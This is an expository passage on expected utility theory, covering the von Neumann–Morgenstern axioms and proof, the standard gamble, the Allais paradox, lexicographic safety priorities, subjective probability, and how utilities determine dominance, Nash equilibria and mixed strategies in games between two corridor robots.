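| Deadline robot | 1 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0 |

Suppose each robot chooses between a sure delay of 3 minutes and a coin toss between no delay and a 10-minute delay, and picks the option with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 for both robots. The linear robot accepts the 3-minute delay because that delay has a utility of 0.7 for it. The deadline robot tosses the coin because the 3-minute delay has a utility of only 0.2 for it. That delay would make it miss the lift, while the coin toss gives it an even chance of catching the lift.

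Ordinal utilities aren't enough to distinguish the robots, because renumbering the outcomes in the same order can reverse which option has the higher average utility. The ranking alone does determine a few choices, such as whether to prefer an even chance of 0 or 10 minutes to an even chance of 1 or 10 minutes.

Averaging utilities also needs a justification, because an agent could instead look only at the worst case or pay extra attention to the spread. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem that derives the averaging from conditions on preferences.

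### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

A lottery p gives each outcome x a probability p(x). If p and q are lotteries and α is a number from 0 to 1, the mixture αp + (1 − α)q is the lottery in which the agent plays p with probability α and q otherwise. We treat the mixture as a single lottery that gives x the probability αp(x) + (1 − α)q(x). This assumes that the agent doesn't care whether chance operates in one stage or two, which someone who enjoys suspense might dispute.

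The theorem has three axioms:

- *Ordering.* The agent's preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive.
- *Continuity.* If p ≻ q ≻ r, there are probabilities α and β, strictly between 0 and 1, for which αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r.
- *Independence.* For any lottery r and any α greater than 0 and at most 1, p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

Continuity means that no lottery is so bad that an agent would refuse every gamble that might lead to it, however small the chance, or so good that the agent would accept every such gamble. Independence is appealing in the case of a coin toss where the agent gets its choice of p or q on heads and gets r on tails. The choice matters only if the coin lands heads, so it seems that r should not affect it.

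Some tastes that seem coherent violate independence. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a diner chooses whichever lottery has a chance of steak closest to one half, and so prefers an even chance of steak to no chance. If we mix each of these half and half with certain steak, the chances become three quarters and one half, and the diner now prefers the second. When lotteries over three outcomes are drawn as points in a triangle, independence requires indifference curves to be straight and parallel.

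### Why the axioms imply expected utility

When Ω is finite, the theorem states that preferences over lotteries satisfy the three axioms exactly when there is a function u from Ω to the real numbers such that

p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

The proof below follows Dean's *Risk and Uncertainty*. Let x⁺ be a best outcome and x⁻ a worst one. If the agent is indifferent between them, it is indifferent between all lotteries, and we can give every outcome utility 0. Otherwise, let L(α) be the lottery that gives x⁺ with probability α and x⁻ with probability 1 − α.

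*A higher chance of the best outcome is better.* Suppose α is greater than β. Since x⁺ ≻ x⁻, independence gives L(α) ≻ x⁻. L(β) is the same as a lottery that gives L(α) with probability β/α and x⁻ with probability 1 − β/α. By independence again, this mixture is worse than L(α), so L(α) ≻ L(β).

*Every outcome has one matching probability.* If x ∼ x⁺, the matching probability is 1, and if x ∼ x⁻, it is 0. For any other outcome x, let α\* be the greatest lower bound of the probabilities α for which L(α) ≻ x. There are two possibilities to rule out:

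- If L(α\*) ≻ x, then by continuity we can mix a little of x⁻ into L(α\*) and still have something better than x. But then a probability below α\* is enough, so α\* was not a lower bound.
- If x ≻ L(α\*), then by continuity we can mix in a little of x⁺ and still have something worse than x. But then every probability up to some number above α\* is too low, so α\* was not the greatest lower bound.

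Therefore x ∼ L(α\*). No other lottery L(α) is equivalent to x, because a higher chance of x⁺ is strictly better. We define u(x) = α\*, so u(x⁺) = 1 and u(x⁻) = 0.

*Substitution.* Independence allows us to replace any outcome in a lottery with the matching mixture of x⁺ and x⁻ without changing how much the agent likes the lottery. Suppose the deadline robot has a ¼ chance of losing 1 minute and a ¾ chance of losing 3. It is indifferent between 1 minute and L(0.95), and between 3 minutes and L(0.2). After both replacements, only the delays of 0 and 10 minutes are left, and the chance of no delay is

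¼ × 0.95 + ¾ × 0.2 = 0.3875

This is the expected utility of the original lottery. In general, p ∼ L(Σ p(x)u(x)). Since the agent prefers whichever of these simple lotteries has the higher chance of x⁺, it ranks all lotteries by expected utility. ∎

The converse is easier to prove. Expected utilities are numbers, so they order the lotteries. Mixing r into both p and q multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by α without changing its sign. And if the expected utility of q lies strictly between those of p and r, some mixtures of p and r have higher expected utility than q and others have lower.

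An agent that satisfies the axioms chooses as if it were maximising an expected value, whether or not it calculates anything.

### How far the numbers are fixed

Let v be any other function whose expected value represents the same preferences. Since x ∼ L(u(x)), the two have the same expected value under v:

v(x) = u(x)v(x⁺) + (1 − u(x))v(x⁻) = [v(x⁺) − v(x⁻)]u(x) + v(x⁻)

The number in square brackets is positive because x⁺ ≻ x⁻. So v is a positive affine transformation of u, which means that it has the form au + b with a greater than 0. Every such transformation also represents the preferences, because it changes the expected utility of every lottery in the same way. ∎

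Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, proves the same result from any two lotteries that the agent does not rank equally, so there need not be a best and a worst lottery. Other notes on MIT OpenCourseWare also show that the utility function exists without them.

Utility in this sense is cardinal. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, but ratios of differences are not. For any outcomes x, y, z and t with z and t not tied,

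[v(x) − v(y)] / [v(z) − v(t)] = [u(x) − u(y)] / [u(z) − u(t)]

because b cancels in each difference and a cancels in the ratio. For the linear robot, the step from 1 minute to none is one seventh of the step from 10 minutes to 3. For the deadline robot it is a quarter. It still makes no sense to say that one outcome has twice the utility of another, or to compare one robot's utilities with the other's.

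This uniqueness applies only to functions whose expected values rank the lotteries. Squaring the linear robot's expected utility leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged, but the result is not the expected value of any function on outcomes.

Denti adds a result that has no counterpart for certain outcomes. Suppose a designer wants a robot to agree with every weak preference of the linear robot but to be indifferent between delays of 1 and 3 minutes. This is easy when the delays are certain, since it only merges two indifference classes. But if the new robot must also satisfy the axioms and agree with the linear robot's weak preferences over lotteries, it must either have the same preferences as the linear robot or be indifferent between all lotteries.

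### Two computer-checked proofs

*Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) proves the theorem in both directions for any non-empty finite set of outcomes, using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof. Its continuity axiom states that if p ≽ q ≽ r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, proved the existence and uniqueness of the utility function in another proof assistant, Lean 4. The proof is valid, but one of its axioms is too strong. Li's continuity axiom applies whenever p ≽ q ≽ r and p ≻ r, including when q is p, where it requires some mixture of p and r to be strictly better than p. But Li's first claim, which follows from independence, is that every such mixture is strictly worse than p. An agent with even one strict preference between lotteries therefore can't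 satisfy all of Li's axioms. The linear robot violates them, since it prefers going alone to any gamble between going alone and a jam.

The existence theorem as Li states it therefore covers only agents that are indifferent between everything. Requiring p ≻ q ≻ r, as the usual axiom does, fixes this. Lean checks only whether a conclusion follows from the axioms, so a person has to check whether the axioms are the right ones.

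A numerical slip in the same paper shows how to use ratios of differences. Li gives Paris, Rome and a remote village the utilities 1, 0.7 and 0, and offers 5, 3.5 and 1 as an equivalent set. Rome's utility is 0.7 of the way from the village's to Paris's on the first scale, but only 2.5/4 = 0.625 of the way on the second, where it should be 3.8, not 3.5.

### The standard gamble

The proof also gives a procedure for measuring utilities, called the standard gamble. A tester chooses a best outcome with utility 1 and a worst outcome with utility 0. For each other outcome, the tester looks for the probability at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise.

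Suppose we don't know the linear robot's utilities and want to measure how it values a 3-minute delay. We offer it a choice between a certain 3-minute delay and a gamble that gives no delay with probability α and a 10-minute delay otherwise.

| Question | Chance of no delay | Robot's choice | Utility lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 minutes | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | gamble | 0.5 and 0.75 |
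| 3 | 0.625 | 3 minutes | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | 3 minutes | 0.6875 and 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.71875 | gamble | 0.6875 and 0.71875 |

Each answer halves the interval, so ten questions give the utility to within 0.001. This procedure gives 0.7 for a delay of 3 minutes and 0.9 for 1 minute. The robot's utilities for the four delays are therefore 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.

These answers alone can't show that the robot satisfies the axioms, because almost any set of matching probabilities in the right order would give a utility function. We need a question whose answer the numbers predict. If we gamble between no delay and 3 minutes instead, the robot should be indifferent to a sure delay of 1 minute when

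α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0.7 = 0.9

which gives α = ⅔. If the robot is indifferent at 0.8 instead, this implies a utility of 0.94 for the 1-minute delay, and we have two measurements that disagree. Either one of the answers was a mistake or no expected utility function fits the robot's preferences.

Such disagreements are partly predictable in people, because one option in a standard gamble is always certain and people tend to favour certainty. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, describe two experiments that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000.

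Let $4,000 have utility 1 and $0 have utility 0. The first choice implies that $3,000 has a utility above 0.8. The second implies that 0.25 times this utility is less than 0.2, so it is below 0.8. The standard gamble resembles the first choice, so the certainty effect would lead it to give a higher utility than a comparison in which both options are risky.

Two other biases can distort the result. People may treat the sure outcome as already theirs and see the gamble's worse outcome as a loss, which they weigh more heavily than an equal gain. This also makes the measured utility too high. People also tend to underweight large probabilities and overweight small ones, which raises the measured utility of good outcomes and lowers that of poor ones. Halving the interval adds another problem, since one wrong early answer confines all later questions to the wrong half.

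A tester can remove the certainty effect by making both options risky. For example, the tester could replace a certain 3-minute delay with a 25% chance of 3 minutes and a 75% chance of 10. The linear robot should be indifferent between this and a 17.5% chance of no delay, with 10 minutes otherwise, because 17.5% is 0.7 of 25%. But this inference relies on the independence axiom, which Kahneman and Tversky's subjects violated.

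### The Allais choices

The best-known challenge to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. It consists of two choices, with the amounts as given in Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022):

- Option A is 100 million francs for certain. Option B is a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
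- Option C is an 11% chance of 100 million, and otherwise nothing. Option D is a 10% chance of 500 million, and otherwise nothing.

A hundred million francs was then worth roughly $285,000. Many people choose A over B and D over C. According to *The Noble Savage*, a 2010 post on the blog The Big Questions, more than half of Allais's respondents made these choices, as did about a third of the blogger's students.

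No utilities for the three amounts fit both choices. If an agent prefers A to B, then

u(100) > 0.1u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(100) > 0.1u(500) + 0.01u(0).

If it prefers D to C, then

0.1u(500) + 0.9u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0), so 0.1u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100).

The second inequality is the first one reversed, so the two contradict each other whatever the utilities are. Risk aversion therefore can't explain the pattern.

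Suppose a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the result. We can then see where independence comes in:

| Ticket | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2–11 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| 12–100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A and B give the same prize as each other for tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. For the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. By independence, anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

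Leonard Savage thought that people who give the common pair of answers have made a mistake. He had given those answers himself, and changed one of them after setting out the tickets in this way. The Big Questions includes a comparison with a man who adds a radio for $93.85 to the car he is buying, then realises he has made an error because he wouldn't pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

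An essay on Read the Sequences argues that people with the common preferences can be exploited. We restate its example with Kahneman and Tversky's amounts. A game has a 25% chance of continuing. If it continues, a switch determines whether the player gets $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000. The switch starts at $3,000. Before the draw, a player with the common preferences pays a cent to move it, because they prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If the game continues, the player pays another cent to move it back, because they prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000.

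A player who foresees the second payment can refuse to make the first. This avoids the loss but leaves them with a 25% chance of $3,000, though they would have preferred a 20% chance of $4,000. They could also leave the switch where their original plan put it, but this goes against what they now prefer. As with the money pumps, the argument depends on Gustafsson's principle of Decision-Tree Separability.

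Some people stand by their answers after seeing the table, which also makes it hard to dismiss the answers as slips. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasises that Allais himself proposed his example as a normative argument about "the rational man" and not the "real man", so he did not mean it as evidence of human error. In the 1970s, a few researchers inspired by Allais asked people to explain their choices and drew conclusions about rationality from the explanations. Mongin (2017), in a draft of the same paper, recommends this method to decision theorists today.

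The outcomes may be wrongly described. Getting nothing after turning down a certain 100 million might be worse than getting nothing in a gamble that would probably have failed anyway. Let u(500) = 1, u(100) = 0.9 and u(0) = 0, and suppose that regret at refusing the certain 100 million subtracts R from the utility of getting nothing in B. The agent then prefers D to C because 0.1 is greater than 0.099. It prefers A to B if 0.9 is greater than 0.901 − 0.01R, which holds when R is above 0.1. The contradiction disappears because B can now lead to getting nothing with regret, an outcome that D can't lead to.

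Koch and colleagues generalize this idea by letting utility depend on what the other option would have yielded, and prove that preferences over these richer outcomes can satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. In one of their examples, utility is the amount received plus 1 − exp(−λr), where r is the amount received minus what the other option would have yielded. When λ is 0.003, this function accounts for both choices that Kahneman and Tversky observed, but the regret involved is very large. Getting nothing when the other option would have paid $3,000 lowers utility by about 8,100, on a scale where each dollar received adds 1. A lower λ would also work, but the reduction would still have to exceed 1,000.

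The formula also assumes that the two options in each pair have separate draws. If a single ticket decides both, as in the table, someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing D knows that C would have paid 100 million, just as someone who draws it after choosing B knows that A would have. Regret that depends only on comparing results ticket by ticket is then the same in both pairs, so it can't explain why people switch. Regret can explain the switch only if the agent minds having given up a certainty more than having given up an 11% chance. Broome's justifiers were meant to settle whether that is a good enough reason to treat the two outcomes as different.

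**Is independence itself too strong?** On this view, a rational agent can care about the whole spread of a lottery, and an outcome can be worth more when it completes a certainty. Theories of this kind usually keep the ordering axiom and weaken independence. In rank-dependent utility, for example, an agent transforms the chance of getting at least a given prize before using it. Keep the same utilities without regret, and let w be the transformed chance. The value of each option is then

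0.9 × w(chance of at least 100 million) + 0.1 × w(chance of 500 million)

Suppose w(0.1) = 0.15, w(0.11) = 0.155, w(0.99) = 0.95 and w(1) = 1. Then A has value 0.9 and B has 0.87, while C has 0.1395 and D has 0.15. The agent therefore chooses A over B and D over C without contradiction. Lowering the chance from 1 to 0.99 reduces its weight by 0.05, ten times as much as lowering it from 0.11 to 0.1 does, although both cuts are 0.01.

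*Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory* (Fishburn 1988) covers a range of such theories, including some that also give up transitivity. With rank-dependent utility, we need a weighting function as well as a utility function to predict the agent's choices. The standard gamble no longer measures utility directly, because the weighting function transforms the matching probability.

The table seems to give a good reason to obey independence if only the amounts of money matter. A designer can build a robot that obeys it, but someone describing an existing agent has to take its preferences as they are. If the agent persistently chooses A and D, no expected utility function over amounts of money represents it, so the modeller has to either include more than money in the outcomes or use a different theory.

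### Putting safety first under risk

Strict priorities conflict with continuity instead. For the robot that put safety first, clearance c was a whole number of metres from 0 to 3, and delay d was a whole number of minutes from 0 to 10. The function 11c − d represented its ranking of the 44 sure outcomes, but using that function to choose between lotteries gives an alarming result.

Suppose the robot can either wait 10 minutes and keep a clearance of 1 metre, or go at once and risk having no clearance. Waiting has utility 1. Going at once has utility 11 if the robot keeps the metre and 0 if it doesn't, so it goes whenever the chance of keeping it is above 1/11. The robot would never accept the certain loss of a metre of clearance to save time, but it will accept a 90% risk of that loss to save 10 minutes. We chose the function only to rank certain outcomes, so we had no reason to expect its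 averages to rank risky options sensibly.

A larger weight lowers the risk the robot will accept, but never to zero. If a metre is worth K minutes, the robot goes at once whenever the risk is below 10/K. If K is a million, this threshold is 1 in 100,000.

To give safety absolute priority under risk as well, the robot would have to compare expected clearances first and expected delays only when those are equal. Let p be a clearance of 1 metre with no delay, q a clearance of 1 metre with a 10-minute delay, and r no clearance and no delay. Then p ≻ q ≻ r, but the robot prefers q to every mixture of p and r that gives r any chance. Continuity requires at least one such mixture to be better than q. The robot's preferences therefore violate continuity, though they satisfy the other two axioms and the set of outcomes is finite.

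Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that the theorem still holds without continuity if each outcome gets a vector of utilities instead of a single number, and the agent compares the expected vectors in dictionary order. Fishburn gave a simpler derivation in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971). For this robot the vector is (c, −d). Waiting gives (1, −10), and going at once with a chance α of keeping the metre gives (α, 0), so the robot waits unless α is 1. Fishburn's derivation sorts the intervals between lotteries into classes, which account for the levels of the hierarchy. The interval between a 10-minute delay and none belongs to a lower level than the interval between no clearance and 1 metre, because any chance of gaining the metre, however small, outweighs avoiding the delay.

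Tiny risks then dominate every choice, as they do with absolute prohibitions. The robot would wait 10 minutes to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing a metre.

A designer could let the robot ignore risks of up to one in a million, but this violates independence. Suppose the robot would wait 10 minutes to avoid a risk of two in a million. If a coin toss first decides whether it makes the trip, the overall risk falls to one in a million, and the robot prefers not to wait. A large finite weight on clearance avoids both problems, as long as the designer chooses it by considering which risks are acceptable and not only how the robot should rank outcomes that are certain.

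### Cardinal utility without lotteries

Cardinal utility can come from comparisons of preference differences as well as from lotteries. Fishburn devotes a chapter of *Utility Theory for Decision Making* to these comparisons, in which the agent judges whether its preference for x over y is stronger than its preference for z over t. If the judgments satisfy suitable axioms, there is a utility function whose differences are in the same order. One axiom requires steps to add up consistently. If the step from x to y is at least as large as the step from x′ to y′, and the step from y to z is at least as large as the step from y′ to z′, then the step from x to z is at least as large as the step from x′ to z′.

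With only four delays, such comparisons narrow down the utilities but don't determine them. For the linear robot, the step from 3 to 10 minutes is larger than the other two steps combined, but that is also true of the utilities 1, 0.95, 0.8 and 0. If the set of outcomes is rich enough to divide any step into equal smaller ones, the comparisons determine the utility function up to a positive affine transformation.

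The direct method need not give the same utilities as a standard gamble. A commuter might say that cutting a delay from 10 minutes to 3 is as big an improvement as cutting it from 3 to none, which puts 3 minutes at 0.5. The same commuter might refuse to swap a sure 3-minute delay for a gamble between no delay and 10 minutes unless the chance of no delay were at least 0.7, which puts 3 minutes at 0.7. These answers are consistent, because only the second involves an attitude to risk. So we can't read the differences between von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities as strengths of preference without a further assumption. The difficulty with the direct method is that no simple choice between two outcomes reveals which of two preferences is stronger, so anyone who defines preference by choice will doubt that the commuter's comparison of improvements has a right answer.

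Trade-offs between two attributes avoid this difficulty because they do show up in choices. Suppose utility is the sum of a term for delay and a term for clearance. If a robot would accept a rise in delay from 0 to at most 4 minutes in exchange for raising its clearance from 1 metre to 2, and a rise from 4 to at most 7 minutes for the same increase in clearance, then the two increases in delay reduce its utility by the same amount.

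The sum exists only if the trade-offs are consistent. With each pair listing the delay first and the clearance second, one condition is that if (x, b) ∼ (y, a) and (y, c) ∼ (z, b), then (x, c) ∼ (z, a). Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026) have checked much of this theory by computer in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*. Their main theorem assumes a cancellation condition of this kind rather than deriving it from the other axioms.

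### When nobody supplies the probabilities

So far, the probabilities have been specified as part of each lottery. But when two robots meet in the corridor, robot i is not given the probability that robot j will yield. Frank Ramsey, and later Savage, showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences.

Denti (2015), in *Subjective Expected Utility*, sets out Savage's version. It has a set of states of the world, a set of consequences, and acts, which assign a consequence to every state. For robot i the relevant states are what j does:

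| Act | If j yields | If j goes |
|---|---|---|
| Go | no delay | 10 minutes |
| Yield | 1 minute | 3 minutes |

The agent ranks acts, and its preferences between bets reveal its beliefs. Suppose one act gives i no delay if j yields and a 10-minute delay otherwise, while another gives i no delay if the lift is on the ground floor and a 10-minute delay otherwise. If i prefers the first act, it considers j more likely to yield than the lift to be on the ground floor. Fishburn describes this as defining "is less probable than" by means of "is preferred to". To get exact probabilities from such comparisons, Savage has to assume that the agent can divide the possible states into ever finer events, such as the results of a long series of coin tosses. His axioms also imply that utilities are bounded.

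Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified this in 1963 by assuming that some probabilities are known. In their theory, an act leads to a lottery in each state, as if a horse race with unknown odds determined which roulette wheel to spin. We can then measure an agent's beliefs by finding a roulette gamble that it considers exactly as good as an act. If robot i goes, it has no delay if j yields and a 10-minute delay if j also goes. So if i is indifferent between going and a roulette gamble with an 85% chance of no delay and a 15% chance of a 10-minute delay, it assigns a probability of 0.85 to j yielding.

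At that probability, the linear robot yields and the deadline robot goes, even though they rank the outcomes the same way and have the same beliefs about what j will do. Going has an expected utility of 0.85 for both. Yielding has an expected utility of 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.87 for the linear robot and 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.8375 for the deadline robot.

The derivation requires that outcomes be worth the same in every state. Koch and colleagues note that otherwise a high value can reflect either a strong belief in a state or a high utility in it. For example, suppose we change robot i's probability that j will yield from 0.85 to 0.5, multiply i's utilities by 1.7 in the state where j yields, and multiply them by 0.3 in the state where j goes. The expected utility of every act stays the same, since 0.5 × 1.7 is 0.85 and 0.5 × 0.3 is 0.15. We therefore couldn't tell from i's choices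 between acts whether i expects j to yield or cares more about what happens when j does.

Savage's states must also not depend on what the agent does. This is a safe assumption when the states are weather conditions, but when they are j's choices, j may be able to observe or predict what i will do and choose accordingly.

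## Combining two utility functions into a game

A game describes both robots' choices together, whereas Savage's theory treats j's choice as a state of the world.

### From pairs of actions to a payoff matrix

Besides the two utility functions, we need a function τ that gives the outcome of each pair of actions. Wooldridge and colleagues write it as

τ : Ac × Ac → Ω

where Ac is the set of actions open to each agent. In the corridor, with i's action first, τ(go, yield) = ω₁, τ(yield, yield) = ω₂, τ(yield, go) = ω₃ and τ(go, go) = ω₄. Agent i's payoff from a pair of actions is the utility of the outcome they lead to, uᵢ(τ(aᵢ, aⱼ)), and j's payoff is uⱼ(τ(aᵢ, aⱼ)). If both robots are linear robots, with utilities of 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0 for delays of 0, 1, 3 and 10 minutes, this gives the following payoff matrix. Robot i's payoff comes first in each cell.

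| | j yields | j goes |
|---|---|---|
| i yields | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7, 1 |
| i goes | 1, 0.7 | 0, 0 |

The robots choose at the same time, with i picking a row and j picking a column. The two numbers in each cell are still on separate scales.

The environment can leave an agent with no influence over the outcome. In one example in the slides, the outcome depends only on j's action. Agent i's payoffs within each column are therefore equal, whatever its utility function, and i has no reason to prefer one action over another.

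The theory below applies only if the payoffs are the players' utilities, not just minutes or money. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation between language models, explicitly assumes that an agent's utility function captures everything the agent cares about, and notes that its games would not otherwise be real dilemmas.

### Dominance

An action a strictly dominates another action b for agent i if a gives i a higher payoff whatever j does, that is, if uᵢ(a, x) > uᵢ(b, x) for every action x that j can take. It weakly dominates b if it never gives i a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one.

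Wooldridge and colleagues define dominance more strongly in their slides. On their definition, one action dominates another if the agent prefers every possible outcome of the first to every possible outcome of the second. Their own prisoner's dilemma fails this test:

| | j cooperates | j defects |
|---|---|---|
| i cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| i defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting gives i more in both columns, 4 against 3 and 2 against 1, so it strictly dominates cooperating. But i prefers mutual cooperation (3) to mutual defection (2), so not every outcome of defecting beats every outcome of cooperating, and on the slides' definition neither action would dominate. The slides later correctly call defecting the dominant strategy. The mistake is easy to miss because the two definitions agree in the slides' first example, where i's utility depends only on its own action. The stronger definition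 compares outcomes from different columns, although i cannot choose the column.

The slides also argue for defecting because it guarantees at least 2. This compares worst cases, and an action with the better worst case need not dominate. In the corridor, yielding has the better worst case, a delay of 3 minutes instead of 10, but going is better if the other robot yields, so neither action dominates the other.

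Eliminating dominated strategies step by step can still solve a game. In CoopEval's version of the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. The table shows one player's payoffs.

| | Other names $2 | Other names $3 | Other names $4 | Other names $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names $2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Names $3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Names $4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Names $5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

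Naming $4 weakly dominates naming $5. Once both players have ruled out $5, naming $3 weakly dominates naming $4, and after that $2 strictly dominates $3. Both players name $2 and get 2 each, though both naming $5 would have given them 5 each. In the first step, a player only has to avoid dominated actions. In the second, they must also expect the other player to do so, and in the third, they must expect the other player to expect the same of them.

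### Equilibrium and efficiency

A pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium if neither agent can get a higher payoff by changing only its own action. We can find such pairs by checking each cell. In the corridor, if both robots go, either would gain by yielding, and if both yield, either would gain by going. The other two cells are equilibria, so exactly one robot goes in equilibrium, but the definition doesn't determine which. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In matching pennies, i and j each show one side of a coin, and i wins if the sides match while j wins if they differ. The loser would always gain by showing the other side, so no cell is an equilibrium.

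An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome is better for one agent and at least as good for the other. The jam is the only inefficient outcome in the corridor, and both robots prefer any of the other three outcomes to it. Mutual defection is the only inefficient outcome of the prisoner's dilemma and also its only equilibrium.

### What the orderings determine

To check whether one action dominates another, whether a cell is an equilibrium or whether an outcome is efficient, we only need to know which of two payoffs to the same agent is larger. We never average payoffs or compare them between agents. We can therefore replace either agent's utilities with any other numbers in the same order and get the same answers, so we don't need to know how the agents choose under risk.

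This is no longer true if an agent can randomise. Suppose i has three actions, and their payoffs against j's two actions are 10 and 0 for the first, 4 and 4 for the second, and 0 and 10 for the third. A coin toss between the first and third has an expected payoff of 5 whatever j does, so it dominates the second action. If we change the 4s to 6s, i still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but the coin toss no longer dominates the second action.

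Each agent can strictly rank the four outcomes of a two-by-two game in 4! = 24 ways, so there are 24² = 576 ways to fill in the matrix. Many of these differ only in their labels, since swapping the rows renames i's actions and swapping the columns renames j's. Because there are no ties, each game appears in exactly four versions, which leaves 576/4 = 144 distinct games.

We can also swap the names of the players. This turns most of the 144 games into a different one, but a symmetric game such as the corridor stays the same. In a symmetric game, we can name the actions so that j's payoffs mirror i's. The whole matrix then depends only on i's ranking of the four outcomes, which gives 24 matrices. Renaming both players' actions together turns each into another matrix for the same game, so there are 12 symmetric games. The other 132 games form 66 pairs, so there are 66 + 12 = 78 strictly ordinal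 two-by-two games, including the corridor and the prisoner's dilemma.

### Mixed equilibria need cardinal utilities

A mixed strategy gives each action a probability. Suppose robot j goes with probability q. For robot i to be willing to randomise, it must be indifferent between going and yielding. Let G be what i gains by going when j yields, and let L be what it loses by going when j goes:

G = uᵢ(ω₁) − uᵢ(ω₂) and L = uᵢ(ω₃) − uᵢ(ω₄)

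Robot i is indifferent when (1 − q)G = qL, which gives q = G/(G + L). If both robots have the same utilities, each goes with probability q in the mixed equilibrium, and they jam with probability q².

| Utilities of ω₁, ω₂, ω₃, ω₄ for i | G | L | Chance that each robot goes | Chance of a jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 (ranks) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0 (linear robot) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
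| 1, 0.95, 0.2, 0 (deadline robot) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1/5 | 1/25 |

All three rows have the same ordering. If we used the ranks as utilities for two linear robots, we would expect them to jam in one meeting in 4 instead of one in 64. Other numbers in the same order could give any probability between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on the ratio of G to L, and such ratios are meaningful only when the utilities are cardinal.

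The result is stranger when i is a linear robot and j is a deadline robot. Robot i's chance of going must make j indifferent, so it depends on j's utilities and not on i's own. In equilibrium the linear robot goes with probability 1/5 and the deadline robot with probability only 1/8, even though the deadline robot has a lift to catch. This makes the mixed equilibrium doubtful as a prediction, especially since an indifferent robot has no reason to pick one probability over another. One response is to interpret i's probability as j's belief about what i will do, and vice versa.

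The mixed equilibrium is also inefficient. Two linear robots each get an expected utility of 0.875 from it, but would each get 0.9 if both yielded. The main attraction of letting players randomise is that every game with finitely many players and actions then has at least one equilibrium, as John Nash proved in 1950. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads half the time.

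### Changes that leave the equilibria alone

Replacing the linear robots' utilities u with 10u + 5 changes 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0 to 15, 14, 12 and 5. G is then 1 and L is 7, so each robot still goes with probability 1/8. The probability cannot change, because the new numbers represent the same preferences over lotteries.

We can also leave the equilibria alone while changing the preferences. Subtract 0.5 from robot i's payoffs wherever j yields:

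| Outcome | i's payoff before | i's payoff after | j's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω₁ (i goes alone) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| ω₂ (both yield) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| ω₃ (j goes alone) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| ω₄ (both go) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Robot i used to rank the outcomes ω₁ ≻ ω₂ ≻ ω₃ ≻ ω₄, but now ranks them ω₃ ≻ ω₁ ≻ ω₂ ≻ ω₄, so it most prefers to yield while j goes. But i does not control whether j yields, and going is still better than yielding by 0.1 if j yields and worse by 0.7 if j goes. The three equilibria therefore have not changed. Someone who saw the robots play only equilibrium strategies could not tell which of the two rankings i has.

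Under the original payoffs, three outcomes are efficient and the robots disagree about which is best. After the change, ω₃ is best for both robots and is the only efficient outcome, so if the building's owner wants to help them, the owner should tell j to go.

A similar change removes the dilemma from the prisoner's dilemma. If we subtract 2 from each player's payoff whenever the other player cooperates, defecting gives 2 and cooperating gives 1, whatever the other does. Defecting still dominates, but both players now prefer mutual defection, which gives each of them 2, to mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 1. The fact that two agents defect is therefore not enough to show that they would both rather have cooperated.

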